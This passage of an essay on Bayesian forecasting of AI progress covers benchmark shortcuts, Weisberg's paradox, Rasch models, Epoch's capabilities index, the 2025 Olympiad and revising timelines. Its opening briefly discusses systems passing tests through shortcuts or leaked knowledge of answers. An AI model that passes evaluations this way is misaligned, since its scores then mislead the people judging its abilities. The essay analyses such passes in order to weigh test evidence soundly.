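A forecaster who learns only that the shortcut exists should move to 27%. If the forecaster also learns that this system used the shortcut, the forecast should fall to 8%, below the starting point of 20%, because systems without the ability are more likely to use it. If an inspection shows instead that the system solved the problems without the shortcut, the forecast should rise to 78%, higher than before anyone found the flaw. The forecaster can therefore learn a great deal from finding out how the system passed.

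The forecast falls to 8% only if systems with the ability seldom take the shortcut. But a system trained only to produce right answers may take the easiest route even if it has the ability. If systems with and without the ability used the shortcut equally often, a pass that relied on it would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the forecast would return to 20%.

Two cases from the previous section differ in this respect. GPT-5.2 probably supplied the unstated "edit_only" parameter because it had seen information about the original repair. Even an excellent programmer would have had trouble guessing that requirement, so the model's apparent use of outside knowledge is little evidence of whether it could have written a repair for a fair task. The pass deserves little weight, but it is not evidence against the model. Brute-force program search on the first version of ARC-AGI is closer to hybrid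 defeat. A system that can work out unfamiliar rules has little need for such a search, so learning that an entry relied on one weakens its score as evidence and also gives some reason to think it can't work out the rules.

### Weisberg's problem

Everything so far assumes that the forecaster can go back and reinterpret the pass. In 2009 the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argued that a standard form of Bayesian updating makes this impossible for some beliefs. The form in question is *Jeffrey conditionalization*, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised for evidence that leaves people uncertain about what they have learned. Someone who glimpses a patch of colour in poor light may come to think it twice as likely to be green as blue without learning anything for certain. Jeffrey's rule takes the new probabilities as its starting point and adjusts other beliefs to fit. If experience changes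 the probability of B, the new probability of any other claim A is

new P(A) = old P(A given B) × new P(B) + old P(A given not-B) × new P(not-B)

The rule leaves the probabilities of A given B and of A given not-B unchanged, a property philosophers call *rigidity*. This seems reasonable, since someone who becomes more confident that a patch is green need not change their mind about what would follow if it were green.

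*For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm* (Huber, 2014) illustrates the problem with an example about a sock. Sophia starts out 10% confident that the sock is red. Looking at it raises her confidence to 90%. She then becomes certain that the lighting makes all socks look red, so her confidence should apparently fall back to 10%, but Jeffrey's rule doesn't allow this.

1. Before Sophia looks, the lighting and the sock's colour are independent in her beliefs. Learning about the lighting alone would not change her view of the colour.
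2. Looking at the sock changes her belief about its colour directly, and the rule adjusts everything else to fit that one change.
3. Because the rule is rigid, the probability of tricky lighting given a red sock stays the same, and so does its probability given a sock of another colour. These two probabilities were equal before she looked, so they are equal afterwards.
4. The lighting and the colour are therefore still independent. When Sophia learns about the lighting, her belief that the sock is red stays at 90%.

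A forecaster can make the same mistake. Suppose that, before the result, the forecaster gives a 20% chance that the system has the ability and an independent 10% chance that the test is the easier kind. After reading about the pass, the forecaster thinks the system is probably capable and records "60% likely to have the ability" as everything the result showed. Under Jeffrey's rule, the chance of an easy test remains 10% whether or not the system has the ability, so the forecaster gives a 6% chance to "able, easy test" (0.6 × 0.1) and a 4% chance to "not able, easy test" (0.4 × 0.1). If the test then proves easy, only these two possibilities remain, and the ability is still 60% likely.

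A second forecaster with the same starting beliefs writes down "it passed" and uses the pass rates from the example. Before the result, the chance that the system has the ability, the test is easy and the system passes is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 1.8%. The chance that it lacks the ability, the test is easy and it passes is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 4.8%. Once the forecaster knows that the system passed and the test is easy, the probability that the system has the ability is 1.8 out of 6.6, or about 27%.

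| What the forecaster treats as the evidence | Before the test | After the pass | After learning that the test was easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60% likely to have the ability" | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| "It passed this test" | 20% | 51% | 27% |

The second forecaster reaches only 51% after the pass, having already allowed for the possibility of an easy test.

### Which premise to give up

Weisberg took the problem as a reason to reject Jeffrey's rule. Most of those who replied kept the rule and rejected some other part of the argument.

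Huber denies that Sophia's belief should fall back to 10%. The argument assumes that looking at the sock directly affected only her beliefs about its colour. Huber points out that she would then have no idea why she became more confident. The cause might have been eyesight, something another person said or even a lapse of rationality, so news about the lighting would give her no reason to change her mind. If she had even a hunch that her eyesight was responsible, her experience would have affected more than her belief about the colour, and the paradox would not arise. Wagner (2011) had already made a similar diagnosis in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*. Wagner rejects the premise that Jeffrey's rule applies to the bare division into "red" and "not red", because rigidity clearly fails there. With a more suitable set of possibilities, the rule lets later discoveries undercut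 earlier evidence.

Huber's reply fits the first forecaster well. Someone who remembers becoming 60% confident but has no record of why can't tell whether news about a particular test matters. Cutting the forecast every time any test proved easy would be irrational. The problem is the missing record, which no updating rule can make up for.

*Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning* (Miller 2016) rejects a different premise. Miller accepts that the updating rule is rigid and that the later discovery should undercut the original belief, but denies that the rule has to create the connection between the two. In Miller's example, a father sees that his daughter's new bike looks green and wonders whether a colleague has slipped him a drug that distorts colours. Miller holds that the experience directly changes the father's beliefs about all four combinations of drug or no drug and green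 or not green. The updating rule then adjusts the rest of his beliefs.

For the forecaster, the four combinations might look like this after the pass:

| | Test is easy | Test is hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System has the ability | 2.7% | 57.3% | 60% |
| System lacks the ability | 7.3% | 32.7% | 40% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

The totals are 60% for the ability and 10% for an easy test, the same as for the forecaster who could not respond to the discovery. But learning that the test was easy now lowers the probability of the ability to 2.7 out of 10, or 27%. How the forecaster should respond to later news depends on the four numbers inside the table, which the two totals don't determine.

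Weisberg anticipated this kind of reply and conceded that it produces the right results. But he objected that evidence can go wrong in many ways, so the list of combinations would be very long, and the reply doesn't explain the hard part, how to work out their new probabilities, which is what an updating rule is for. Miller answers that every version of conditionalization has this gap, because each starts from some beliefs that experience has already changed rather than from raw experience.

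Weisberg's objection matters somewhat in practice for forecasters, because few people could fill in the four numbers above by intuition, let alone a table that also covered contamination, lenient graders and unreported attempts. But they rarely need to, because a test result is easier to state than a visual experience. A forecaster can write down "it passed", estimate how often each kind of system would pass each kind of test, and calculate the table from those estimates.

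In *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, Gallow accepts Weisberg's argument and gives up the standard rule. On Gallow's alternative, the evidence an experience provides can depend on conditions such as the lighting. Sabeen, for example, sees a cube that looks red. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red, and if it is trick lighting, she has no evidence about the colour. She should update separately within each possibility and average the results, weighted by her confidence in each. She starts out 90% confident that the lighting is normal and 50% confident that the cube is red, so her new confidence that it is red is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%. If she then learns that the lighting is a trick, she returns to 50%, because only the second possibility remains.

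Gallow warns against simplifying the evidence to the single statement "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red". That statement rules out only a green cube under normal light, so learning it would raise Sabeen's probability of trick lighting from 10% to 18%. She has no reason for that change, because she thought trick lighting was as likely to make the cube look green as red, and that the cube was as likely to be green as red.

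Gallow's basic rule has the opposite limitation. It never changes the probability of the background conditions, even when it should, so Gallow extends it. In the example, systems of both kinds pass the easier test more often, so a pass should raise the probability that the test was easy, but the basic rule would leave that probability unchanged.

Cassell's reply, *Higher-Order Beliefs and the Undermining Problem for Bayesianism* (2019), rejects Weisberg's description of the person in the example. Cassell argues that anyone in Weisberg's cases must have *higher-order* beliefs, which are beliefs about one's own beliefs, such as "I think the sock is red because it looks red". Cassell also argues that once the description includes these beliefs, the problem disappears and rigidity is no longer an obstacle.

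Sturgeon holds that undercutting always needs such beliefs. *Undercutting Defeat* argues that he is right about beliefs that come straight from experience, but that Pollock's account is roughly right for beliefs that people infer from other beliefs. A forecast based on a benchmark score is an inference, so if the paper is right, a forecaster doesn't need a theory of their own psychology to respond to news about a test. They can ask how well the score supports the conclusion.

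### Recording the score

The dispute about Jeffrey's rule is still open, but forecasters can usually avoid the problem by recording the test result ("it scored 25% on this test") as evidence instead of a conclusion about ability ("it can do research mathematics"). If someone then finds a flaw in the test, the forecaster can recalculate by asking how likely each kind of system was to score 25% on the flawed version. This can't be done from the conclusion alone, because it leaves out the test.

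FrontierMath scores needed two corrections in opposite directions, one because problems were easier than their reputation suggested and one because errors had held scores down. A forecaster who had recorded the score could make both corrections, in either order, but one who remembered only an overall impression of the system's ability would have to guess how much of that impression came from FrontierMath.

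Sometimes a correction is itself mistaken. In Pollock's example, Herbert's report casts doubt on the belief that all swans are white, and Simon's remark about Herbert's incompetence restores it. Similarly, a critic might claim that a test has a shortcut, and a later inspection might show that the shortcut doesn't work. A forecaster who went from 60% to 27% because of the critic's claim should then restore the ratio of 6 and return to 60%. This is difficult if the forecaster recorded only the latest forecast and not the score and original pass rates.

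Forecasters who didn't record their pass rates can sometimes recover the ratio from their old forecasts. If the pass alone moved the forecast from 20% to 60%, the odds rose from 0.25 to 1.5, so the forecaster treated the pass as having a ratio of 6. This method fails if the forecaster updated on several pieces of news at once, because the change in the odds then combines their effects.

Even a score can be doubted. Gallow makes a similar point about the cube. Sabeen could avoid the problem of trick lighting by recording only that the cube appears red, but she might later learn that she had taken a drug that made her a poor judge of appearances, so the more cautious statement can be doubted too. A developer can likewise misreport a score, or leave out how many attempts the system had. "The developer reported 25% on the original version of the test, with one attempt per problem" is therefore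 a better record than "it scored 25%". It remains true if the score proves wrong, and the forecaster can see from it which later corrections apply.

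## When the difficulty of the test is itself uncertain

When a system passes a test, a forecaster learns about the test as well as the system. The system may be better than the forecaster thought, or the test may be easier, and the pass alone can't show which. Suppose the forecaster gives a 20% chance that a new system can do original research and, independently, a 20% chance that the test is the easier kind. The table shows what happens in 1,000 such cases, using the same invented pass rates as before.

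| | Cases | Pass rate | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the ability, easy test | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Has the ability, hard test | 160 | 60% | 96 |
| Lacks the ability, easy test | 160 | 60% | 96 |
| Lacks the ability, hard test | 640 | 10% | 64 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 292 |

The system has the ability in 132 of the 292 passes, so the forecaster should go from 20% to 45%. Certainty that the test was hard would have justified 60%. The test was also easy in 132 of the 292 passes, so the forecaster should now think it 45% likely that the test was easy, up from 20%. (The two figures match only because of the numbers in this example.)

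A modest doubt about the test has a large effect because a system without the ability passes the easy test six times as often as the hard one. Even a 5% chance that the test is easy would limit the rise to 55%.

The forecaster should average the pass rates, weighted by the probability that the test is hard or easy, before calculating the likelihood ratio. A system with the ability passes 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66% of the time, and a system without it passes 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20% of the time. The ratio is 3.3, which takes the forecaster to 45%. Averaging the likelihood ratios of the hard test (6) and the easy test (1.5) instead gives 5.1 and a forecast of 56%, which is too high.

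### Conservation of expected evidence

Suppose an expert review will soon establish how hard the test was. If it was easy, the forecaster should fall to 27%, and if it was hard, the forecaster should rise to 60%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by how likely each outcome now seems, is

0.45 × 27% + 0.55 × 60% = 45%

This is the forecast the forecaster already holds. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains why the two must match: the forecast you expect to hold, on average, after seeing the evidence must equal the one you hold now. The essay gives the example of witch trials, where accusers took a woman's fleeing as proof of guilt. Staying therefore had to make her guilt less likely, but the accusers explained it away by saying the devil had kept her from leaving.

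The possible changes don't have to be equal in size. LessWrong's reference entry, also called *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, explains that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. For example, the forecaster who gave only a 5% chance of an easy test has a forecast of 55% after the pass, and now sees a 15% chance that the test was easy. The review will therefore probably raise the forecast by 5 points, but it has a small chance of lowering it by 28.

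Two people can read the same news and rightly change their forecasts by different amounts. A forecaster who was certain the test was hard has to drop from 60% to 27% when it proves easy. One who allowed a 20% chance of an easy test drops only from 45% to 27%, because they had already made part of the correction. The size of the drop therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster has overcorrected.

An audit that finds nothing wrong should also change the forecast. Suppose an audit detects an easy test 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds a problem, the forecaster at 45% should fall to 27%. If it finds none, the forecaster should rise to 55%, because the audit would probably have caught an easy test. A forecaster who lowers the estimate after every bad audit but never raises it after a clean one will be too pessimistic on average.

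### The Rasch model

Real tests come in more than two degrees of difficulty. Psychologists often place people's abilities and the difficulties of test questions on a single scale, so that only the distance between them matters. The simplest version, named after Georg Rasch, is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A system whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher, 88% if two units higher, and 27% if one unit lower.

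Suppose a forecaster thinks a system's ability is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the system passes a task with a difficulty of 2. The pass is six times as likely at ability 3 as at ability 0, so the higher values gain probability. If the forecaster then learns that the difficulty was really 0, they redo the calculation from their original beliefs, using the pass rates for a difficulty of 0.

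| Ability | Before the test | After a pass at difficulty 2 | After a pass at difficulty 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 7% | 16% |
| 1 | 25% | 17% | 24% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 29% |
| 3 | 25% | 45% | 31% |
| Mean | 1.5 | 2.14 | 1.75 |

The pass first raised the mean by 0.64, and the correction removes 0.39 of that, or 61%. As in the earlier examples, this kind of correction can't lower the estimate below its starting point, here 1.5.

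The formula also shows why one system's results on one test can't separate the system's ability from the test's difficulty. A system with an ability of 3 passes a task of difficulty 2 as often as a system with an ability of 1 passes a task of difficulty 0. More tasks of the same unknown difficulty would give a more precise estimate of the gap between ability and difficulty, but wouldn't determine either value.

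Results from other systems can help the forecaster judge how difficult a task was, and so revise the estimate of a new system's ability without testing it again. Suppose the forecaster thinks the task's difficulty is equally likely to be 0 (easy) or 2 (hard). After the new system passes, the mean estimate of its ability is 1.88 and the chance that the task was easy is 65%. An older system, whose ability is known to be 0, then tries the same task. If it passes, the chance that the task was easy rises to 89% and the estimate for the new system falls to 1.79. If it fails, the estimate for the new system rises to 1.94.

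### How Epoch AI estimates both at once

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this reasoning to hundreds of results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had been tested on only some of the benchmarks, but there was enough overlap to connect them. Two models' scores on the same benchmark show which model is more capable, and one model's scores on two benchmarks show which benchmark is harder. A computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores, so no expert has to judge how hard a benchmark is.

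The formula is the Rasch model with one addition, a slope for each benchmark that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, about 145 on the index. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models better if their capabilities are close to 145, but it hardly separates models far above that level, which all score near 100%, or models far below it, which all score near 0%.

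Ho and colleagues found that their estimates fit the data equally well if the same number is added to every capability and every difficulty, so they had to choose a zero point. They used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark. The current index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By November 2026, the highest score Epoch AI had recorded was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. These numbers only give positions relative to other models and benchmarks. An event such as AI doing most AI research has no scores, so forecasters can't use the index to tell how far above 174 it lies, or whether it belongs on the same scale.

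Ho and colleagues also warn that they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them and difficulty is hard to estimate from low scores. In the Rasch model, a system 4 units below a task's difficulty passes 1.8% of the time and one 6 units below passes 0.2% of the time, a difference barely detectable with a few hundred questions. By the law of expected evidence, a forecaster who expects a new benchmark to prove easier than first estimated should allow for that when the first good score arrives, rather than wait for the estimate to be corrected.

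Perfect scores create the same problem at the other end. Under the formula, no finite capability gives an expected score of 100%, so Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, an expected score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 22 points above it. The choice of cut-off can therefore matter, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

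Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026. The index now has a range of plausible values for each capability and difficulty, and Epoch publishes a 90% interval for each AI model. A forecaster can use the width of that interval to judge how much a correction to one benchmark is likely to matter. If an AI model has scores on 20 benchmarks, a mistake about one of them should move its estimate only a little.

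### The 2025 Olympiad

A test reveals most about a system when some of its tasks are close to the limit of what the system can do. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off this creates for test designers. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is sensitive only near that level, but if their difficulty varies widely, there are few questions at each level and the results are noisy. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has only six problems, so how much it reveals about a system depends heavily on how hard those problems happen to be.

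In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), just enough for a gold medal. Greg Burnham, who had written beforehand about what the contest might show, concluded in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the result revealed little about progress. He relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. In *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, Chen (2025) describes a rating of 5 as very easy by Olympiad standards, 25 as medium, 40 as hard and 50 as "brutal", meaning that perhaps fewer than five contestants solve the problem.

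| Problem | Rating | Burnham's view of the problem | What the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | One insight is enough | Solved it with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | 20 | A long grind | Solved it by grinding |
| 3 | 25 | The obvious approach works | Solved it much as people do |
| 4 | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases | Solved it much as people do |
| 5 | 15 | The obvious approach works | Solved it much as people do |
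| 6 | 50 | Demands creativity, abstraction and a long proof | Did not find the right answer |

An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. This one had five problems with difficulty ratings of 25 or below and one rated 50. Since 2000, only one other contest has had at least five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems have been rated 50.

AI systems had already reached the level of the five solved problems. In May, Google had announced that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved a US national olympiad problem rated 30. AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The 2025 results therefore couldn't even show whether general language models had caught up with AlphaProof. Burnham accepted that the gold medals should change the mind of anyone who didn't know about the earlier results.

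To estimate roughly how wide an interval this leaves, suppose that five points on Chen's scale equal one unit in the Rasch model (an invented conversion). The next table shows the chance that a system of each ability would solve the first five problems and fail the sixth.

| Ability on Chen's scale | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result | 7% | 28% | 57% | 77% | 81% | 71% | 49% |

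The result is strong evidence against an ability of 20, but it is only 1.4 times as likely at an ability of 40 as at 30, so it barely distinguishes a system that can do medium-hard problems from one that can do hard ones. A sixth problem with a rating of 40 would have been much more useful. Solving it would have favoured an ability of 45 over 30 by about 10 to 1, and failing it would have favoured 30 over 45 by about 2 to 1.

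The ratings are also less exact than the calculation makes them appear. Chen calls them personal opinions and assumes a well-trained student, because practice on a similar problem can turn an impossible problem into a trivial one. Contestants' scores also measure difficulty imperfectly. Problem 3 of the 2017 Olympiad had an average score of 0.042 out of 7, but Chen gave it the same rating, 40, as Problem 2, which averaged 2.304. Chen says that contestants used up their time on Problem 2, and that many students solved Problem 3 when they later tried it on its own.

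A problem's difficulty can also differ between people and machines. The easiest problem of 2025 involves geometry, and a person who notices that one of the lines must cover a side of a triangle can finish quickly. MathArena tested publicly available models on it, and none could solve it. The gold-medal models proved the same step with paragraphs of algebra, perhaps because they lack spatial intuition.

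Burnham, who otherwise had a low opinion of the result, saw it as evidence that a model can be reliable where mistakes are hard to detect. The models had a single submission for each problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, even though computers can't automatically check proofs in ordinary language. MathArena had given public models more help by having each one generate 32 solutions and judge them itself in a knockout tournament, but the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still earned only about a third of the points.

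Reliability and ability are hard to separate in the Rasch model. A system that solves medium problems 99% of the time must have an ability 4.6 units above their difficulty. Under the invented conversion, that is a rating of 48, so it should also solve about 40% of brutal problems. Burnham distinguishes the two, saying that the contest showed a gain in reliability but couldn't show whether the models had also become able to solve harder problems. This distinction makes sense if careless errors and missing ideas are separate reasons for failure, but a single ability number can't represent both.

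Later tests narrowed the interval for a related model. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that the public version of Deep Think, which is weaker than the one that won gold, failed all ten attempts at each of two 2024 Olympiad problems, rated 35 and 40. Both problems were public before the model's training data ended, so a correct solution might have come from memory, but the failures were still informative. AI systems have since achieved perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad, which shows that newer models can solve hard Olympiad problems.

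### If the benchmark was easy, is the target easier too?

So far, learning that a test was easy has only weakened the evidence for a system's ability. Some people would draw the opposite lesson, because if experts thought a task was years away and it proved easy for a machine, they may also have overestimated the difficulty of the target event. The system can then be less able than it seemed and still be closer to the target.

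FrontierMath provides some support for this. It rates each problem from 1 to 5 on how much background knowledge, precision and creativity it needs. Epoch AI compared these ratings with Deep Think's results. The model did worse on problems that needed more knowledge (a correlation of −0.22) or more precision (−0.24), but the creativity ratings barely correlated with its results (−0.09). This is probably because knowledge can replace creativity. Someone who has read the right paper doesn't need to reinvent its method, and even the problem's author may not know that the method is already in print. If the same is true of AI research, experts who regard it as mostly creative work may overestimate how long it will take to automate.

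The Rasch example shows how large this effect must be to bring the target closer. Suppose the forecaster had put the target's difficulty at 5. After the pass at difficulty 2, the system's mean ability was 2.86 below the target. When the test's difficulty is revised from 2 to 0, mean ability falls by 0.39, so the target comes closer only if its expected difficulty falls by more than 0.39.

| Change in the target's expected difficulty | Ability | Target | Distance |
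|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 2.14 | 5.00 | 2.86 |
| No change | 1.75 | 5.00 | 3.25 |
| Falls by 0.39 | 1.75 | 4.61 | 2.86 |
| Falls by 1 | 1.75 | 4.00 | 2.25 |

In this example, the condition seems easy to satisfy because a single pass is weak evidence of ability, so the target's expected difficulty has to fall by only a fifth as much as the test's. Suppose instead that the system answered half of several hundred equally difficult questions correctly. The forecaster would put its ability very close to the difficulty of those questions. If the forecaster then lowered the estimated difficulty from 2 to 0, the estimate of ability would also fall by about 2, and the target would have to become easier by the same amount to stay at the same distance. It is therefore much harder to argue that the target is nearer when the benchmark is large and there is little other evidence about the system.

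The forecast for the target also depends on why the benchmark was easy. If models had seen the answers or could guess them, forecasters misjudged only that benchmark, and the target is no easier than before. If the questions were sound and models solved them in ways experts had thought impossible for a machine, similar methods might work on the target. Most of the flaws described in earlier sections are specific to one benchmark, but forecasters who underestimated how much broad knowledge helps in mathematics are more likely to have made the same mistake about other tasks.

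If learning that the test was easy would bring the target closer, learning that it was hard must move the target further away, so a forecaster can't consistently bring the date forward whichever way the review comes out. Take the forecaster who is 45% confident that the system has the ability and 45% confident that the test was easy. With the earlier figures, the event has a 35% chance within two years if the system has the ability and 10% if it doesn't. Suppose an easy test would raise these to 50% and 20%, because it would suggest that research is easier to automate. Confirmation that the test was easy would then put the event at 28%, and proof that it was hard would put it at 25%. Before either arrives, the forecast should be 26%, so proof that the test was hard should lower it slightly, even though it makes the system look more able.

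### Evidence that could separate the two readings

The most direct evidence would come from tasks that resemble the target. Suppose the forecaster learns that the benchmark's difficulty was 0 rather than 2, then tests the system on a small piece of real AI research that seemed to have a difficulty of 4. If only the benchmark was easier than believed, the system has a 13% chance of completing the research task. If the task is also 2 units easier than it seemed, the chance is 45%. A success would be evidence, at odds of about 3.4 to 1, that the target is easier too, and a failure would be evidence, at about 1.6 to 1, that only the benchmark was. Several such tasks would distinguish the two possibilities, provided the forecaster chose the tasks before seeing which ones the system could do.

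Forecasters can also ask why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. It was nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories (0.68) as for those in the same category (0.79). In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham describes two worlds that would produce this pattern. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all at once because their customers want them all.

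A benchmark that proves unexpectedly easy is better news about the target in the deep world than in the contingent world. In the deep world, whatever made the benchmark easy for the system would probably help with research as well. In the contingent world, the developer may have trained the system on similar problems and would have to do new work for the target.

Burnham saw slight evidence for the contingent world in a second pattern in the scores. Anthropic's Claude models tended to be good at long computer tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, which matched the company's apparent priorities. Such differences persisted in September 2026, when Epoch AI's *AI in math* put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167. These gaps are small beside the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so most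 of the progress has been shared across fields. But GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone, and a forecaster who knew only that score would have overestimated its position in software engineering.

Burnham's proposed test is to find an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and see whether its scores follow the general pattern. If they do, developers probably didn't produce the improvement by training for that particular skill. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual for a model.

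No single order of difficulty fits both people and AI models. Most people do almost perfectly on the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI and little better than chance on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore estimates four abilities for each model and each group of people: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. These four estimates predicted scores that the researchers had held back much better than a single scale did.

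A model with four abilities lets a forecaster ask which of them the target needs. If AI research depends mostly on long practical tasks, learning that a science test was easy should barely change the forecast. But the model needs far more data than the 6% of possible scores that exist. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs disagreed about what the four abilities were. Even with assumptions such as "experts are at least as good as average people at everything", four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which shifted the projected dates for AI overtaking people by months to years.

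## Revising the median and revising a tail probability

A forecast of when AI will do most AI research usually combines several accounts of how that might happen. In one, AI systems speed up their own development and the event comes within two years. In another, progress goes on much as before and the event takes decades. The forecaster gives each account, or *scenario*, a weight and a range of dates, and the overall forecast is their weighted average:

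chance of arrival by a date = sum of (scenario's weight × chance of arrival by that date in the scenario)

A benchmark score can change the weights in this sum by making the fast scenario more likely. It can also change the dates by moving arrival earlier within a scenario whose weight stays the same. A forecaster who learns that the benchmark was easy has to undo whichever change the score caused. Changing the weight of an unlikely, fast scenario mostly affects the tail probability, while changing the dates in the main scenario mostly affects the median.

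### Two corrections that lead to the same forecast

A hypothetical forecaster gives 10% to arrival within two years and spreads the other 90% evenly over years 5 to 45, which puts the median at 22.8 years. The forecaster had given arrival within two years only 5% before the benchmark result raised that probability to 10%. The benchmark then proves uninformative, so its corrected likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability returns to 5%. This halves the chance of arrival within two years but moves the median only to 23.9 years.

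The median moves so little because the correction shifts only a small amount of probability. It lowers the cumulative probability at 22.8 years, the old median, from 50% to 47.2%. The cumulative probability rises by about 2.4 percentage points a year around that point, so the new median is a little over a year later.

Another forecaster gives the fast scenario 5% for reasons unrelated to the benchmark, such as reports of how much AI already helps researchers inside AI companies. This forecaster used the benchmark to judge how long ordinary progress would take, and spread the other 95% over years 5 to 25. When the benchmark proves easier than believed, the forecaster extends that range to years 5 to 45. The median moves from 14.5 to 23.9 years, and the tail probability stays at 5%.

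| | Benchmark supported the fast scenario | Benchmark supported the dates in the slow scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within two years | 10% → 5% | 5% → 5% |
| Median | 22.8 → 23.9 years | 14.5 → 23.9 years |
| Chance of no arrival in the first 15 years | 68% → 71% | 48% → 71% |

The two forecasters end up with identical forecasts, although one halved a tail probability and the other moved a median by more than nine years. Which revision a forecaster should make depends on which scenario the benchmark supported, and how, so the news about the benchmark isn't enough to decide. If the benchmark supported both the weight of the fast scenario and the dates in the slow one, the forecaster should correct both.

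If the second forecaster skipped this question and moved the whole curve 9.4 years later, the new forecast would leave no chance of arrival within two years. That would discard a 5% probability that never depended on the benchmark.

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, revised mainly the early part of a forecast of when AI research would be fully automated. Greenblatt had thought AI might progress unusually fast that year, perhaps enough for systems to complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August. Progress was somewhat faster than in the past but involved no large jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered the chance of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and the chance by the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. The odds of the earlier date fell by almost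 half and those of the later date by less than a fifth, because the lack of a large jump counted mainly against scenarios in which automation comes very soon. Greenblatt saw a case for raising the 2033 figure, since another year of steady growth made the trend safer to extrapolate, but thought the disappointing progress outweighed this.

When a forecast consists of successive stages, the medians for the stages may not add up to the median for the whole. Imagine two independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, but there is only a 36% chance that both take one year, so the median for the two together is 11 years. Greenblatt describes a milder version in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), where the median dates for two milestones are about 3.5 years apart, but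 the median time between them, provided the earlier one comes before 2035, is only about 1.75 years. A forecaster who corrects the estimate for one stage should therefore recalculate the whole distribution instead of adding the extra months to the final median.

### Extending a trend

Many forecasts of AI research automation depend on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's *50% time horizon* is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which METR predicts that the system will succeed half the time.

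METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects some common misreadings of time horizons. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a system works by itself for 16 hours, since AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean the system can do any two days of office work, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the human times come from skilled people new to the project, who take longer than someone who knows it well.

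The statistics behind the horizon are close to the Rasch model. METR uses the logarithm of the human completion time as the task's difficulty, and estimates an ability and a slope for each AI system. Every doubling of task length therefore counts as an equal step in difficulty. If horizons have been doubling at a steady rate, a forecaster can estimate the time until they reach some target length:

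time to arrival = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

For an invented example, let the measured horizon be 16 hours, the doubling time six months and the target 1,024 hours, which is about half a year of full-time work. The horizon has to double six times, which takes three years. If the scores overstate task length by a factor k at every date, the doubling time is still right but the present horizon is lower, and arrival slips by

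delay = doubling time × log₂(k)

With k = 4, the true horizon is four hours and the delay is two doublings, or one year. The delay is much longer if only the latest measurement is four times too high. If the trend began at one hour two years ago, the true horizon has grown from one hour to four in that time, so it doubles once a year instead of twice.

| What is wrong | Present horizon | Doubling time | Doublings still needed | Time to arrival |
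|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 hours | 6 months | 6 | 3 years |
| Every measurement is four times too high | 4 hours | 6 months | 8 | 4 years |
| Only the latest measurement is four times too high | 4 hours | 12 months | 8 | 8 years |

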